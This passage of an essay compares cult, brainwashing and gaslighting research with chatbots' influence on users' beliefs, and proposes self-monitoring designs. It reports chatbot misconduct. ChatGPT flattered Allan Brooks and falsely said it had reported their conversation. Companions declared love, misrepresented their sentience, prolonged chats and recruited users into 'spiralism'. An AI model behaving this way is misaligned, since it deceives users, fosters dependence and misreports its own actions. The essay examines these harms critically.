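In the 1950s, the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 40 people about "thought reform", the Chinese Communist programme of confession and re-education. Fifteen were Chinese people who had fled the country after indoctrination at universities, and the others were Westerners. His 1961 book describes eight features of the settings where thought reform took place:

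1. **Milieu control.** The group controls what members hear from outside and, eventually, what they allow themselves to think.
2. **Mystical manipulation.** Leaders stage events that seem spontaneous or divinely planned.
3. **Demand for purity.** Members divide the world into pure and impure, and feel guilty for falling short.
4. **Confession.** Members have to reveal their faults, and the group can use what they reveal.
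5. **Sacred science.** Nobody may question the doctrine, which the group also presents as scientific.
6. **Loaded language.** Stock phrases bring discussion to an end.
7. **Doctrine over person.** When a member's own experience or memory conflicts with the doctrine, the doctrine wins.
8. **Dispensing of existence.** The group decides whose lives count, so leaving it is terrifying.

Lifton offered these as a description, without a questionnaire or cut-off score. The sociologist James Richardson notes in *A critique of brainwashing claims* that Lifton gave detailed information about only 11 of the 40 people.

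Steven Hassan, an American counsellor and former member of the Unification Church (the "Moonies"), turned similar ideas into a checklist called the BITE model, which covers the control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. According to Freedom of Mind's *BITE model* (2023), a page from Hassan's own organisation, not every controlling group uses every method, but some methods are universal, such as deceiving members and teaching them to distrust critics and former members.

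Hassan (2020) tested the model in *The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* by asking 1,044 people how often 132 statements had been true of a group they knew. One statement was "Asking critical questions was viewed as rebellious." People who rated one statement highly tended to rate the others highly too, and a single factor, which Hassan named authoritarian control, accounted for 35 per cent of the variation in answers. This suggests that the statements measure something consistent, but it gives little support to the model's division of control into four kinds.

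He also reports a reliability of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, but a questionnaire with 132 statements can reach that figure when the average correlation between them is only about 0.3. This kind of reliability shows only that people answered consistently, which they would also do if they all disliked their former group.

Hassan found his participants through his websites and social media, and through online forums for former Mormons, Jehovah's Witnesses and Scientologists. As he notes, many may have already known the BITE model and described their past in its terms. He also included some groups that he doesn't consider controlling, such as the Boy Scouts, but he analysed everyone's answers together, so the study can't show whether his questions distinguish controlling groups from others.

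Chambers, Langone and colleagues (1994) developed the Group Psychological Abuse Scale by asking 308 former members of 101 groups to rate, from 1 to 5, how well 112 statements described their group. They kept 28 statements, seven each for compliance, exploitation, mind control and anxious dependency (relying on a group while fearing what would happen if one left). Total scores can range from 28 to 140, with a midpoint of 84, and the former members averaged 110.7.

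A high average was to be expected because the researchers mostly approached people through organisations that warn against cults. They also had no comparison group. They cite a master's thesis by Adams (1993), which found that former members of a church that many people call a cult gave it higher scores on all four parts of the scale than former members of a mainstream Christian student group gave theirs. This is some evidence that the scale can tell groups apart.

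The mind-control part has a more basic flaw. In two of its seven statements, people rate directly whether the group used mind control or coercive persuasion. They can agree only if they already accept the theory the scale is meant to help test. The average ratings for these two statements were 4.6 and 4.5 out of 5. Chambers and colleagues advised using the scale only for research. Two decades later, Rodríguez-Carballeira and colleagues (2015) reported that scientists still had no strong consensus on what defines psychological abuse in groups.

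### How people leave

Hassan's own departure shows how several influences can combine. He joined the Unification Church in 1974, aged 19, after three women who hid its name and purpose invited him to an estate in upstate New York. Within two weeks he believed that its founder, Sun Myung Moon, was the Messiah. Two years later, short of sleep, he fell asleep while driving a fundraising van and hit a lorry at 80 miles an hour. After hospital treatment, he got permission to visit his sister. His father was waiting there and begged him to listen to former members. Hassan agreed, to prove he hadn't been brainwashed, and on the fifth day he changed his mind about the church.

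Few people in his survey left with that much help. When asked how they got out, 40 per cent chose disillusionment while still a member, 28 per cent chose information on the internet, 18 per cent chose a book, a former member or some other outsider, and fewer than 2 per cent chose counselling. The answers add up to 100 per cent, so people apparently had to choose one. Someone whose private doubts led them to search the internet could have chosen either of the first two.

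Chambers and colleagues asked how important various reasons had been, with 1 meaning "very important" and 2 "important". Becoming aware of manipulation averaged 1.59, a disillusioning experience with the leader 1.65, feeling abused or exploited 1.73, and time away from the group 1.98. Time away was rated the least important of these but is the most informative, because it is an event that other people could confirm, whereas "becoming aware of manipulation" is already an explanation.

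Cult counsellors often hope that people will recognise how they have changed when they see evidence of their earlier selves. Hassan recommends asking parents, siblings, childhood friends and former teachers what someone was like before joining, and collecting the person's writings. He gives the example of someone who loved to read and write but stopped, and might even want to throw out what they had written. He would also record changes for the better, such as giving up drugs. Together these records form a baseline, though one assembled only after the person has joined. Neither survey reports how often an old letter or family photograph helped anyone to leave, so the idea is plausible but largely untested.

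### The case against brainwashing

Few people who volunteered for the Unification Church's workshops became lasting members, although many parents in the 1970s believed the workshops could convert almost anyone. The British sociologist Eileen Barker surveyed 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend, according to BRIN, a British archive of religious statistics. The Spectator's 1984 review of her book reports that only 10 per cent of those who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4 per cent were full-time members two years later. These rates were low despite the church's use of flattery. Someone in Liverpool told Barker that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

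A method that fails with 96 people in 100 isn't irresistible. Opponents of the church reply that 4 per cent is remarkable when joining means giving up one's job and home. They point out that only about 1 per cent of the audience at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward, and those people then went back to their ordinary lives. The comparison is loose, because people who sign up for a weekend are probably more interested than people in a stadium. Both sides can be right about the numbers, because a method can have no effect on most people and a very large effect on a few.

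Richardson adds that people leave these groups as well as decline to join them. More than 57,000 people joined the Children of God, later called The Family, over 25 years, but it had only about 3,000 adult members at the end of that period. He also argues that brainwashing theories misread the early research, in which Lifton and his contemporary Edgar Schein found that thought reform usually produced compliance but seldom lasting belief, even in prisoners. The theory is convenient because it lets parents blame the group for their child's choice and former members blame it for a choice they regret.

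A convenient theory can still be true, and figures on joining are little help in explaining why people stay. Hassan describes a proposal by the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki that the idea of brainwashing is most useful for explaining why people remain in groups that make them miserable. Someone who leaves may lose their family, job and friends at once. Fear of those losses could keep people in a group that had no special power to recruit them.

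In the 1980s, the American Psychological Association (APA) appointed a task force under the psychologist Margaret Singer to study deceptive and indirect persuasion. Supporters of brainwashing theories had hoped the association would back them. In a May 1987 memo, an APA board refused to accept the task force's report, saying it "lacks the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach necessary" for the association's approval (American Psychological Association, 1987). One outside reviewer wrote that "brainwashing" explains nothing. The other complained that the report relied on anecdotes and self-selected people, and noted that the dependency it described could also occur between patients and doctors.

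Some scholars have since cited this memo as a verdict that brainwashing is unscientific. Amitrani and Di Marzio (2000), in *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association*, spent two months looking for the memo and found that, near the end, the board says it does not have enough information to take a position. They also report that during a legal deposition, task force member Michael Langone was once handed a copy that lacked the ending, apparently because of a photocopying fault, which he noticed because he had received an original copy.

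### Accounts given afterwards

The finding most relevant to AI users is that people who leave a group may adopt someone else's explanation of what happened to them. Some families hired "deprogrammers", who confronted members with arguments against the group, often after kidnapping them. Richardson describes research by the psychologist Trudy Solomon, published in 1981, which found that former Unification Church members who had been deprogrammed often adopted the deprogrammers' explanation, including the belief that the church had brainwashed them. A later survey of 154 former members of several groups similarly found that the more contact people had had with organisations opposed to cults, the more closely their views of their old group matched the stereotype of a cult.

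*Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts* supports the same conclusion. Of 66 people who had left, 23 reported serious emotional problems afterwards. An average of almost four years after leaving, most still felt a good deal of loyalty to the church and its beliefs. Those who had been deprogrammed were more negative about the church, and had themselves coerced other members into leaving.

This pattern has two possible causes. Former members may have learned the brainwashing explanation from the people who got them out, or those with the worst experiences may have been most likely to contact an anti-cult organisation. The second is less plausible for members whom deprogrammers seized by force, since they hadn't chosen the contact, though their families may have acted because these members were in a worse state.

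The negative accounts could still be true under either reading. Someone who learns a theory from a deprogrammer may have learned something true, much as a patient may first understand their symptoms when a doctor names the disease. But an account formed after learning the theory isn't independent evidence for it. Hassan, for example, writes that learning about Lifton's eight criteria was central to his decision to leave, so he got his explanation and his account of the experience in the same week.

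Accounts from contented members have the same weakness. Richardson cites research in which members of the Unification Church felt they got more from their church than young Presbyterians and Catholics got from theirs. They may have, but they were also explaining their lives in terms the church had taught them. Barker (2011) argues that social scientists' methods produce more reliable information than most media or even personal experience.

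Former members may also exaggerate how much they have changed. *Cult experience* (1997) studied 61 people who had left the Church Universal and Triumphant, an American religious group. They described their first impressions of the group as non-abusive but saw it as more abusive by the time of the study. They probably gave both ratings after leaving, so the ratings of their first impressions depended on memory. Recall bias would have made the two ratings more similar, so these people either remembered well or overstated the contrast because they believed so firmly in their own awakening.

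Suppose the mother reads a newspaper article about people deluded by a chatbot. A month later, she may explain her change of mind about phones in the article's terms, much as James recognised himself in the article about Allan Brooks. The article may be right about her, but to find out how much it has affected her account, she would need a version from before she read it. Before reading other people's stories or joining a support group, she could write half a page on why her view changed, date it and give it to her sister. If she later tells the story differently, a friend can compare the two versions and ask what new evidence she has.

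Interviewers could ask people harmed by chatbots how they stopped, whom they have talked to since, and where they first heard terms such as "AI psychosis". Many of the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study belonged to a support group. Their chat transcripts predate whatever they learned there, so the transcripts are better evidence of what happened than interviews would be, although membership may still have influenced who volunteered.

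### Coercive control and gaslighting

Research on abusive relationships concerns influence by one person, without a group or a doctrine. The American sociologist Evan Stark popularized the term "coercive control" with a 2007 book. He argued that much domestic abuse is a continuing pattern that counting assaults misses. An abuser may cut his partner off from her friends, track where she goes, control her money and set rules for cooking, clothes and phone calls. She gradually loses the freedom to run her own life, sometimes with little or no violence. England and Wales made controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship a crime in 2015.

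A pattern of psychological abuse is harder to measure than a single act of physical violence. McLindon, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Psychological Abuse in Relationships Scale*, note that earlier questionnaires defined psychological abuse inconsistently. They developed a new one with people who had experienced abuse and with academic experts, and asked 765 Australian women about 31 kinds of behaviour and their effects. The harms the paper describes include losing a sense of agency and belief in oneself. These are close to the changes that matter in belief drift, but the questionnaire is about deliberate abuse by a partner and may not work for software.

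Gaslighting is the part of this research closest to the problem of unreliable records. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of AI agents, cites the sociologist Paige Sweet's 2019 work and defines gaslighting as severe emotional abuse in which someone manipulates a victim to undermine their sense of self and perception of reality. The name comes from a play in which a husband dims the gas lamps and insists that his wife is imagining it.

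Sweet argued that victims believe an abuser over what they saw themselves because gaslighting depends on inequality. An abuser can draw on the stereotype that women are irrational, or on the likelihood that the police or a court will believe him. On this view, a lie about what happened works when people, including the victim, already find the liar more credible than the victim. Later research by Klein and colleagues (2025), which *Agents of Chaos* also cites, describes the results as confusion, helplessness and a loss of contact with one's own feelings and beliefs.

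An assistant has no motive to make its users doubt their sanity, but they may trust its memory over their own. If the mother remembers writing that she was worried about sleep, and the assistant replies that she has always been relaxed about phones, she may assume the assistant is right. Even if the error came from a bad memory summary and not from deceit, she would still doubt something she had remembered correctly.

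### A log the other person can't reach

Advocates for abuse victims commonly suggest keeping a dated log of incidents. The usual advice goes roughly like this:

- **Write soon after each incident.** Record the date, time and place, what happened, the exact words where possible, and any witnesses.
- **Keep facts apart from interpretation.** "He took my car keys at 8.15 and said I was too upset to drive" is more useful later than "he was controlling again".
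- **Keep the original evidence,** such as messages, voicemails and photographs, as well as the description of it.
- **Store everything where the abuser can't get at it.** A trusted friend's house or a locked drawer at work may be safe. A shared computer or an online account whose password he knows is not.
- **Leave out anything he mustn't read,** since a log that becomes evidence in court may reach him.
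- **Don't keep one if finding it could provoke him.** An advocate can help to judge the danger.

The advice to keep a log has practical and legal reasons. A court can see a pattern in forty dated entries that it would miss in one, and a police officer can check them against phone records. Many victims also say that rereading a log reassures them that they didn't imagine things, but its effect on people's trust in their own memory seems to be untested. Trials of safety planning have generally tested whole packages of advice, so they can't show what the log contributes.

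The mother is in no danger from her assistant, so she can use the method without the precautions against violence. She can also note in her diary each time her memory and the assistant's account disagree. She writes down her own version first, then looks for a record that could settle it, such as the exported transcript or a message to her sister. After ten disagreements, she will know roughly how often she was right.

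It is reasonable to distrust one's memory a little, given what is known about recall bias. Reasonable doubt is usually about something particular, and an independent record can settle it. Gaslighting makes victims doubt everything and rely on the abuser to settle those doubts. If the mother was right in eight of the ten disagreements but gave way in seven, she is trusting her memory too little.

### Four signs to look for

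Research on cults and research on coercive control both describe behaviour that someone can count without deciding whether any belief is true. Four signs seem most useful for AI users. The table's descriptions of groups draw on Hassan's survey and the abuse scale by Chambers and colleagues.

| Sign | In a controlling group or relationship | What the mother could count | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
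| Fewer outside contacts | The group discourages friendships with outsiders, or a partner drives friends away | How many people she asked about her son in the past month | He has had an easy month, or a close friend has moved |
| One source for judging all others | Other beliefs are wrong, and critics are evil | Of the last ten times the assistant and someone else disagreed, how often she asked the assistant who was right | It gave sources, and she read them |
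| Doubt treated as failure | Critical questions are rebellion, and problems are the member's own fault | How often she dropped a doubt after reassurance that contained no new evidence | The doubt was trivial |
| Loss of trust in one's own memory | A partner denies what happened | How often she asked the assistant what she used to think, and whom she believed when they differed | She is tired, or really had forgotten |

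She should make the first count in January, because later counts mean little without a starting point. Someone who used to ask nine people for advice and now asks two may be isolated, but a person who has always had two close friends isn't. An informant can check part of her count by answering the questions about whom she consults.

A count of disagreements is informative only if the person keeping it also records who was right, since it can be sensible to trust an accurate source over a careless one.

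None of the four signs has a defined cut-off, and nobody has shown that they detect gradual changes in belief among AI users. A person's view can also change a lot without any of the four appearing. The signs are better suited to detecting dependence on a single source, which can develop whether or not any particular belief changes.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A cult leader wants followers, money or obedience, and an abuser wants control. An assistant may have no aim beyond answering the question, although the company that runs it wants people to keep using it. A hidden instruction can give it another aim, as in the basic-income experiment. An assistant also has no group of members who watch the mother, report her doubts or shun her if she leaves.

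The nearest thing to a group is "spiralism". *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) describes it secondhand, from an article in The Verge. The AI researcher Adele Lopez found thousands of conversations in which users and chatbots discussed a mystical force called "the Spiral" and a duty to spread the word about it. According to Lopez, the chatbots recruited the users. But many of the accounts that users set up to preach attracted few or no readers, so most believers seem to have had a chatbot for company rather than other believers.

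Leaving an AI assistant is also far easier than leaving a cult. The mother can close the app without losing her home, her job or her sister. Stopping may be painful for someone who has come to love a chatbot, and some companion apps respond to a goodbye by trying to prolong the conversation, but these difficulties are much smaller than the losses Zablocki had in mind. Since time away helped some people to leave cults, she could try a month without the assistant at little risk, and learn something from how hard she finds it.

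The largest difference is that controlling groups punish doubt, while ChatGPT reassured Allan Brooks when he doubted his discovery. Adler describes it doing the same when Brooks later doubted that it had really reported the conversation to OpenAI. Nobody threatened Brooks, so his answers to a questionnaire about punishment for asking questions would have shown no problem.

*YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) builds a theory on this difference. It uses literary criticism to examine transcripts of chatbot conversations, and argues that chatbots influence people by affirming them, not by inducing negative emotions. Close reading is good for noticing how a conversation works, but it can't measure how much the affirmation changed anyone's beliefs or how often similar praise has no effect.

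Others compare AI directly to cults and abuse, but on weaker evidence. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) compares one chatbot's tactics to those of abusive partners and sect leaders. It relies on a news report about a man who killed himself after a chatbot told him that he loved it more than "her" and that they would live together in paradise. The resemblance is striking, but one case can't show a general pattern. Hassan suggested in 2020 that his model would be essential for dealing with AI, but he presented no data on this.

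The most detailed evidence comes from Moore and colleagues, who studied 19 users' transcripts. In every user's transcripts, the chatbot claimed romantic love or a strong friendship and misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Hassan's model includes both deception and declarations of affection. Moore and colleagues also suggest that the extreme amount of time users spent with chatbots may reflect social isolation. Such isolation can happen without a rule against outsiders, because long conversations with a chatbot leave less time for other people. But all these users had reported harm, and the study didn't use a cult scale.

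If the mother filled in the Group Psychological Abuse Scale about her assistant, the score would probably be close to the minimum of 28, because the assistant doesn't dictate her sex life, approve of violence or threaten her with damnation. The score would be the same whether her confidence in her belief about phones and sleep had stayed at 85 per cent or fallen to 60.

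## Assistant features that support or distort self-monitoring

An assistant can help people keep track of their opinions because it can ask questions on schedule and already holds the conversations that may have influenced those opinions. Some users want this kind of help. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, a participant whose version had no memory wished it could look for patterns in past conversations. But an assistant that asks the questions, stores the answers and interprets them is measuring its own influence.

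ChatGPT's yearly look back at a user's chats excludes anyone who has turned memory off, including people who did so to limit the assistant's influence. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, it is available only to users who have turned on both saved memories and chat history and have chatted more than a minimum amount.

Companies also have a commercial interest in regular check-ins. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about how long they stayed. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. A monthly question about the mother's opinions would bring her back every month even if the answers were useless.

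### Four points at which to intervene

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues identify four points at which people can check their own thinking while using an assistant. They suggest simple if–then rules for each, such as these:

| Point | Rule | What the mother might do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a session | If a decision has real consequences, consult an independent source as well | Ask the school nurse about phones too |
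| Calibrating confidence | If an answer feels unusually persuasive, ask for the strongest counterargument | Ask for the best case that phones do harm sleep |
| Detecting drift | If you keep rephrasing the same question, pause or widen the inquiry | Stop after asking twice whether she is overprotective |
| Deciding to act | If the stakes are high, wait before acting | Leave a week between deciding on a phone and buying it |

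The paper proposes these rules but leaves testing them to future research. The rule for detecting drift seems the weakest, because people have to notice that they are repeating themselves. The paper also suggests a weekly review, which doesn't depend on noticing anything. The rule about counterarguments relies on the assistant for the opposing case, so a biased assistant could supply a poor one.

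### Exports and dated quotations

A full export of a user's data is the most useful feature for self-monitoring, because other people can analyse it without the assistant. People in the European Union have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Companies could fill the gaps in today's exports by adding the model version and memory notes used for each reply. The main risk is that the user then uploads the file to the assistant and relies on its summary.

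Memory could also quote users instead of summarising them. An entry would give the date, a link to the conversation and the mother's exact words, including any doubt she expressed. The nearest existing feature is the list of sources that ChatGPT sometimes shows under a reply, which can include past chats and saved memories. OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the reply. The list also disappears when a user shares the conversation through a link, so a friend reading it can't see which memories ChatGPT used.

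Accurate quotations can still mislead if the assistant chooses which ones to show. Suppose the mother made 30 remarks about phones, 20 of them worried and 10 relaxed. If the assistant picked three at random, all three would be relaxed only about 3 per cent of the time. But if it searched for remarks that fitted her present, relaxed view, it could easily find three, and she might conclude that she had always been relaxed. Misleading quotations could also change what she believes now, as false records did in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments. The feature should follow a fixed rule, such as showing her first remark about phones each month, and report how many it left out.

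### Visible changes to memory

An edit history would let users see when a note changed and its earlier wording, as Wikipedia's does for articles. ChatGPT's version history covers saved memories, while its newer system keeps rewriting a summary. Users can correct the summary or select "Don't mention this again" for a particular item. The second option makes ChatGPT refer to the item less often, so an opinion could disappear from view even though the original chat or file remains.

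According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, people who allow Claude to remember sensitive topics see a notice each time it does so. Users can also view and copy Claude's whole memory, so the mother could save a copy every three months and compare the copies herself. She may find little about phones, because Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains that the memory focuses on work and may not keep unrelated personal details that users import. She should also make a copy before resetting the memory, since Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* notes that a reset can't be undone.

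A complete edit history would conflict with privacy because it would preserve notes that people deleted for good reasons. A reasonable compromise is to record the date of a deletion but not the deleted text. Companies could still undermine the history by logging users' edits but omitting the software's, which users are least likely to know about.

### What memory does to users

*Tailored to you*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, is the most direct test of how memory affects people over repeated sessions. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for relationship advice. One version had no memory of earlier sessions, another received summaries of them, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

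The chatbot's memory made less difference than many people fear. Participants felt closer to the chatbot each day, but no more so when it remembered them. In a final task, they had to reject impossible suggestions for using a household object. Those who had used the chatbot with memory accepted no more of these suggestions than the other participants did. They accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could be due to chance.

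*Tailored to you* reports another exploratory result. Participants disclosed more about themselves from one session to the next, and the number of disclosures rose about 60 per cent faster when the assistant had memory than when it did not. Yet both groups rated their conversations as similarly personal. If an assistant asked the mother whether she was telling it more than before, she might not know, but a friend could count the disclosures in her transcripts.

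After the five days, people who had used the version with memory or the one without personalisation were less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice than before. Those whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile showed no such drop. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that remembers yesterday's conversation seems more like a person and so replaces people more easily, but this can't explain the drop among people who used the version without personalisation. Every participant used a chatbot, so we can't tell from the study what would have happened without one.

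If the assistant's memory also stores baseline answers, the assistant can tailor its replies to them. The mother's reasons include a story about her niece staying up past midnight. In Jiang and colleagues' debates between people and chatbots, both sides were most likely to change their stance in exchanges where people told personal stories. Storing details like these could therefore make the assistant more persuasive or more likely to give way to her, and either could affect the belief she is trying to measure.

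ChatGPT's temporary chats reduce this risk. They don't create new memories, and users can choose an unpersonalised version that doesn't use existing ones either. But if the mother saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one and may affect later replies.

### Repeating a question without the old answer

An app could store the mother's January questions and show them again in September, word for word. It would hide her old answers and the assistant's view until she had finished answering. Nobody seems to have tested this in an assistant.

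The language model shouldn't respond to her answers. If it replied to her 60 with "That's a thoughtful change" or asked what had made her less worried, she might answer the next question differently. Commercial chatbots often keep conversations going this way. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of AI companions, reported that their companions ended every turn with another question. When one participant left for school, his companion told him it wanted to hear that night how his day had gone.

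A friendlier chatbot can also increase use. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a persona designed to build a relationship with users increased sessions by about 7 per cent and total time by about 11 per cent. If the mother's check-in used a similar persona, it might increase her exposure to the influence that the check-in was supposed to monitor. A plain form that closes after the last question would avoid this.

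### Counterarguments and outside warnings

Users can ask for a counterargument as needed or, as Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest, give the assistant a standing instruction to play devil's advocate. The mother should answer her baseline question before reading a counterargument, because a good one may change her mind. The assistant could also offer a counterargument that is easy to refute, leaving her surer of her view. She can reduce this risk by asking for the best case for each side in separate new chats, without giving her own view, and showing both cases to the school nurse.

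*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that prompts people to reflect without relying on the assistant they are using. The extension sends each reply from ChatGPT or Claude to another company's model, which flags problems such as flattery or unjustified certainty. It hid these flags from the 45 participants, all frequent chatbot users, for the first week, then showed them in the second week, on about 44 per cent of replies.

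Of the 45 participants, 44 agreed that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed much less. They asked for a source, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot in 10.8 per cent of their next messages after a visible flag and 8.7 per cent after a hidden one, a difference that could be due to chance. They also reported looking for other viewpoints less often in the second week, with the average falling from 3.64 to 2.93 on a five-point scale.

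The tool may have reassured some people too much. Of the five whose trust in chatbots rose, four said this was because of the extension or because it hadn't flagged certain replies. But in an earlier test, the auditing model agreed with the researchers only 75 per cent of the time about whether a conversation contained a problem, so the absence of a flag was weak evidence. The study had no comparison group, and people may have used chatbots for different tasks in the second week. Still, it shows why a message such as "No drift detected" would be risky. Along with any verdict, the mother should see her two answers and the usual size of her error.

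### Reminders during long sessions

ChatGPT interrupts long sessions to suggest a break. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* says all users get these reminders. Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?* describes the sample OpenAI published in 2025. It begins "Just checking in" and asks whether this is a good time for a break. Users have to press "Keep chatting" to continue.

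The closest evidence on whether such reminders work comes from gambling. The review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* found mixed results across nine studies of general pop-up messages. In one study, negative messages that asked people to evaluate themselves were associated with more gambling. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, by contrast, cites experiments in which questions such as "Do you need to think about a break?" affected players more than plain information did.

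Reminding people of a limit they set themselves looks more promising. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment with 59 students who chose a spending limit before playing a simulated slot machine. Of those who saw a reminder, 90 per cent kept to their limit, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The experiment was small and the gambling wasn't real, but an assistant could easily copy the idea. If the mother chose 20 minutes for conversations about her son, the app could remind her of that limit instead of making a vague suggestion.

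AI companies could also test different reminders, as a Norwegian gambling company did with mandatory breaks. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* describes how researchers assigned online players who had played for an hour to breaks of different lengths, including 90 seconds, 5 minutes and 15 minutes. A similar study of chatbot users could record how long they chatted and ask about their opinions the next morning. Chat length alone is a poor measure of belief change, because people can change their minds in a short session or spend a long one on routine tasks such as tax forms.

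### Sending results to someone else

The mother could choose someone to receive her results, so that she can't quietly ignore a change she dislikes. ChatGPT has a similar feature for emergencies. OpenAI announced it in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) and explains how it works in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. An adult user nominates one other adult, who has to accept within a week. If software detects a serious concern about suicide and trained reviewers agree, the contact receives a short message encouraging them to check in. The message gives the general reason but no part of the conversation.

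A feature for tracking opinions could use the same arrangement, with consent from both people and little information shared. The assistant shouldn't write the message, though, because "She has become more open-minded about phones" and "She has stopped worrying about sleep" could describe the same change from 85 to 60. The contact should receive the two numbers directly from whoever stores them, because an assistant may claim to have sent a report when it hasn't, as Adler found in Allan Brooks's case.

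With this feature, unlike the others, a controlling partner could insist on being the contact and use the results to monitor what someone thinks. Users therefore need to be able to stop sharing at any time without giving a reason.

### What the law requires

Laws on companion chatbots so far deal mainly with deception and suicide, not slow changes in belief. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to tell users they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the company knows the user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is AI and that they should take a break. Both states require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who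 express suicidal thoughts. Neither requires companies to show users how their opinions have changed or to keep earlier versions of notes about users.

The reminders may not achieve much. WUWM's *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* reports on a researcher who thinks they could harm users. An article by researchers in MSUToday (2026) argues that there is no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment, because people who feel attached to chatbots already know they aren't human. In UWM's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, one of the researchers, Celeste Campos-Castillo, explains that people may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. The researchers also warn that reminders could cause distress. Their argument draws on related research, not a trial of the laws, but it fits the evidence that knowing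 about an influence often fails to stop it. The mother has always known that her assistant is software, but she can't tell from this whether her credence has moved.

### A design that divides the work

The conflict becomes much smaller if the assistant only reminds the user, and someone else handles the questions, answers and scoring. The mother could arrange it like this:

1. In January, she writes her questions and gives them to a survey service with no connection to an AI company, perhaps one that a university runs. She also agrees on a scoring rule, which sets how large a change must be to count and how to use the control questions.
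2. She enters four dates in the assistant's settings. On each date, the app displays "Your questions are due" before she can type anything. The words are fixed, and the language model plays no part.
3. She closes the assistant and answers on the service's website, which shows the original questions but none of her earlier answers.
4. The service dates and locks her answers and sends her sister a hash of the file.
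5. After the September set, the service applies the scoring rule and releases the same table of numbers to the mother and the colleague she chose as an informant.

| Who | What they can see | What they can alter |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant and its company | Her conversations and the reminder dates | Whether and when the reminder appears |
| The survey service | Her questions, answers and scores, but not her conversations | The stored answers, though the sister's hash would expose a change |
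| The mother | The questions, and her old answers after the September set | Her new answers, but not the locked ones |
| Her sister | The hashes and their dates | Nothing in the file, though she could lose the hashes |
| Her colleague | The final table | Nothing in the file, only how she describes it to others |

A calendar could send the same reminders and would collect less information about her. The assistant's only real advantage is that it can remind her just before she uses it, when she most needs to answer. Putting the dates in a calendar as well would give her a backup if the assistant's reminder doesn't appear.

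The service shouldn't email her the answers, because ChatGPT's memory can draw on connected apps such as Gmail and the assistant could still see them.

Researchers could test whether the design works with a 12-week experiment that randomly assigns people to four groups. The first group would use the divided design. In the second, the assistant would ask the questions, store the answers and describe the results. The third would use the divided design with calendar reminders instead of the assistant's. The fourth would have no monitoring.

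In the sixth week, every participant writes two short texts with an AI writing tool, on topics the researchers draw by lot. The tool's suggestions are slanted on one topic and balanced on the other. Earlier experiments suggest that the slanted suggestions will change opinions without most people noticing. Participants consent in advance to using tools that may be biased, and the researchers explain everything at the end. Interviewers who don't know which group people are in also ask everyone about both topics at the start and finish.

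The experiment would mainly compare the shift each system records with the shift the interviewers find. If the interviewers find that people moved 0.36 SD towards the tool's side but the assistant's own check-in records only 0.15 SD, the check-in misses more than half of the change. With about 400 people finishing in each group, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between two systems. Researchers would also ask people whether and how their views had moved, both before and after showing them any results, since an accurate record is of little use if people don't believe it.

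Researchers testing these check-ins should also compare how long each group uses the assistant. If people whose assistant runs the check-ins use it much more than the unmonitored group, the monitoring is increasing their exposure to the assistant. If calendar reminders work as well as the assistant's, the assistant doesn't need to be involved.

### Would anyone use it?

The strongest practical objection is that few people would do all this, since the mother's schedule lasts a year and is unpaid. Elangovan and colleagues offered up to $100 for a two-week study, yet only 45 of the 134 eligible people they found installed the extension correctly and finished.

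*LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) describes a field trial in which participants received reports intended to help them save resources. Of those whose messages an AI had personalised, 70 per cent opened at least one report and replied at least once, compared with 57 and 58 per cent in the other groups. That is a low bar for participation, but it suggests that AI personalisation makes people more likely to take part. In self-monitoring, however, a personalised message asking a mother about phones could also influence her answer. An app could safely adapt the time of the reminder to her habits while keeping the words fixed.

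The objection is probably right about the full procedure, which best suits research panels and people with a particular reason to worry. A panel of a few hundred volunteers could detect shifts that affect many users, most of whom would never need to fill in a form. Everyone else could answer ten questions once, seal the answers in an envelope and set a calendar reminder for next year.

Companies can best help people who haven't kept their own records by offering features that require no preparation. Complete exports, dated quotations and edit histories would preserve evidence for someone who only later starts to wonder whether their beliefs have changed. More people would use an assistant that runs the whole check-in than would keep a written record in an envelope, but they would be better off without the assistant if it hid changes and assured them that their beliefs were the same.
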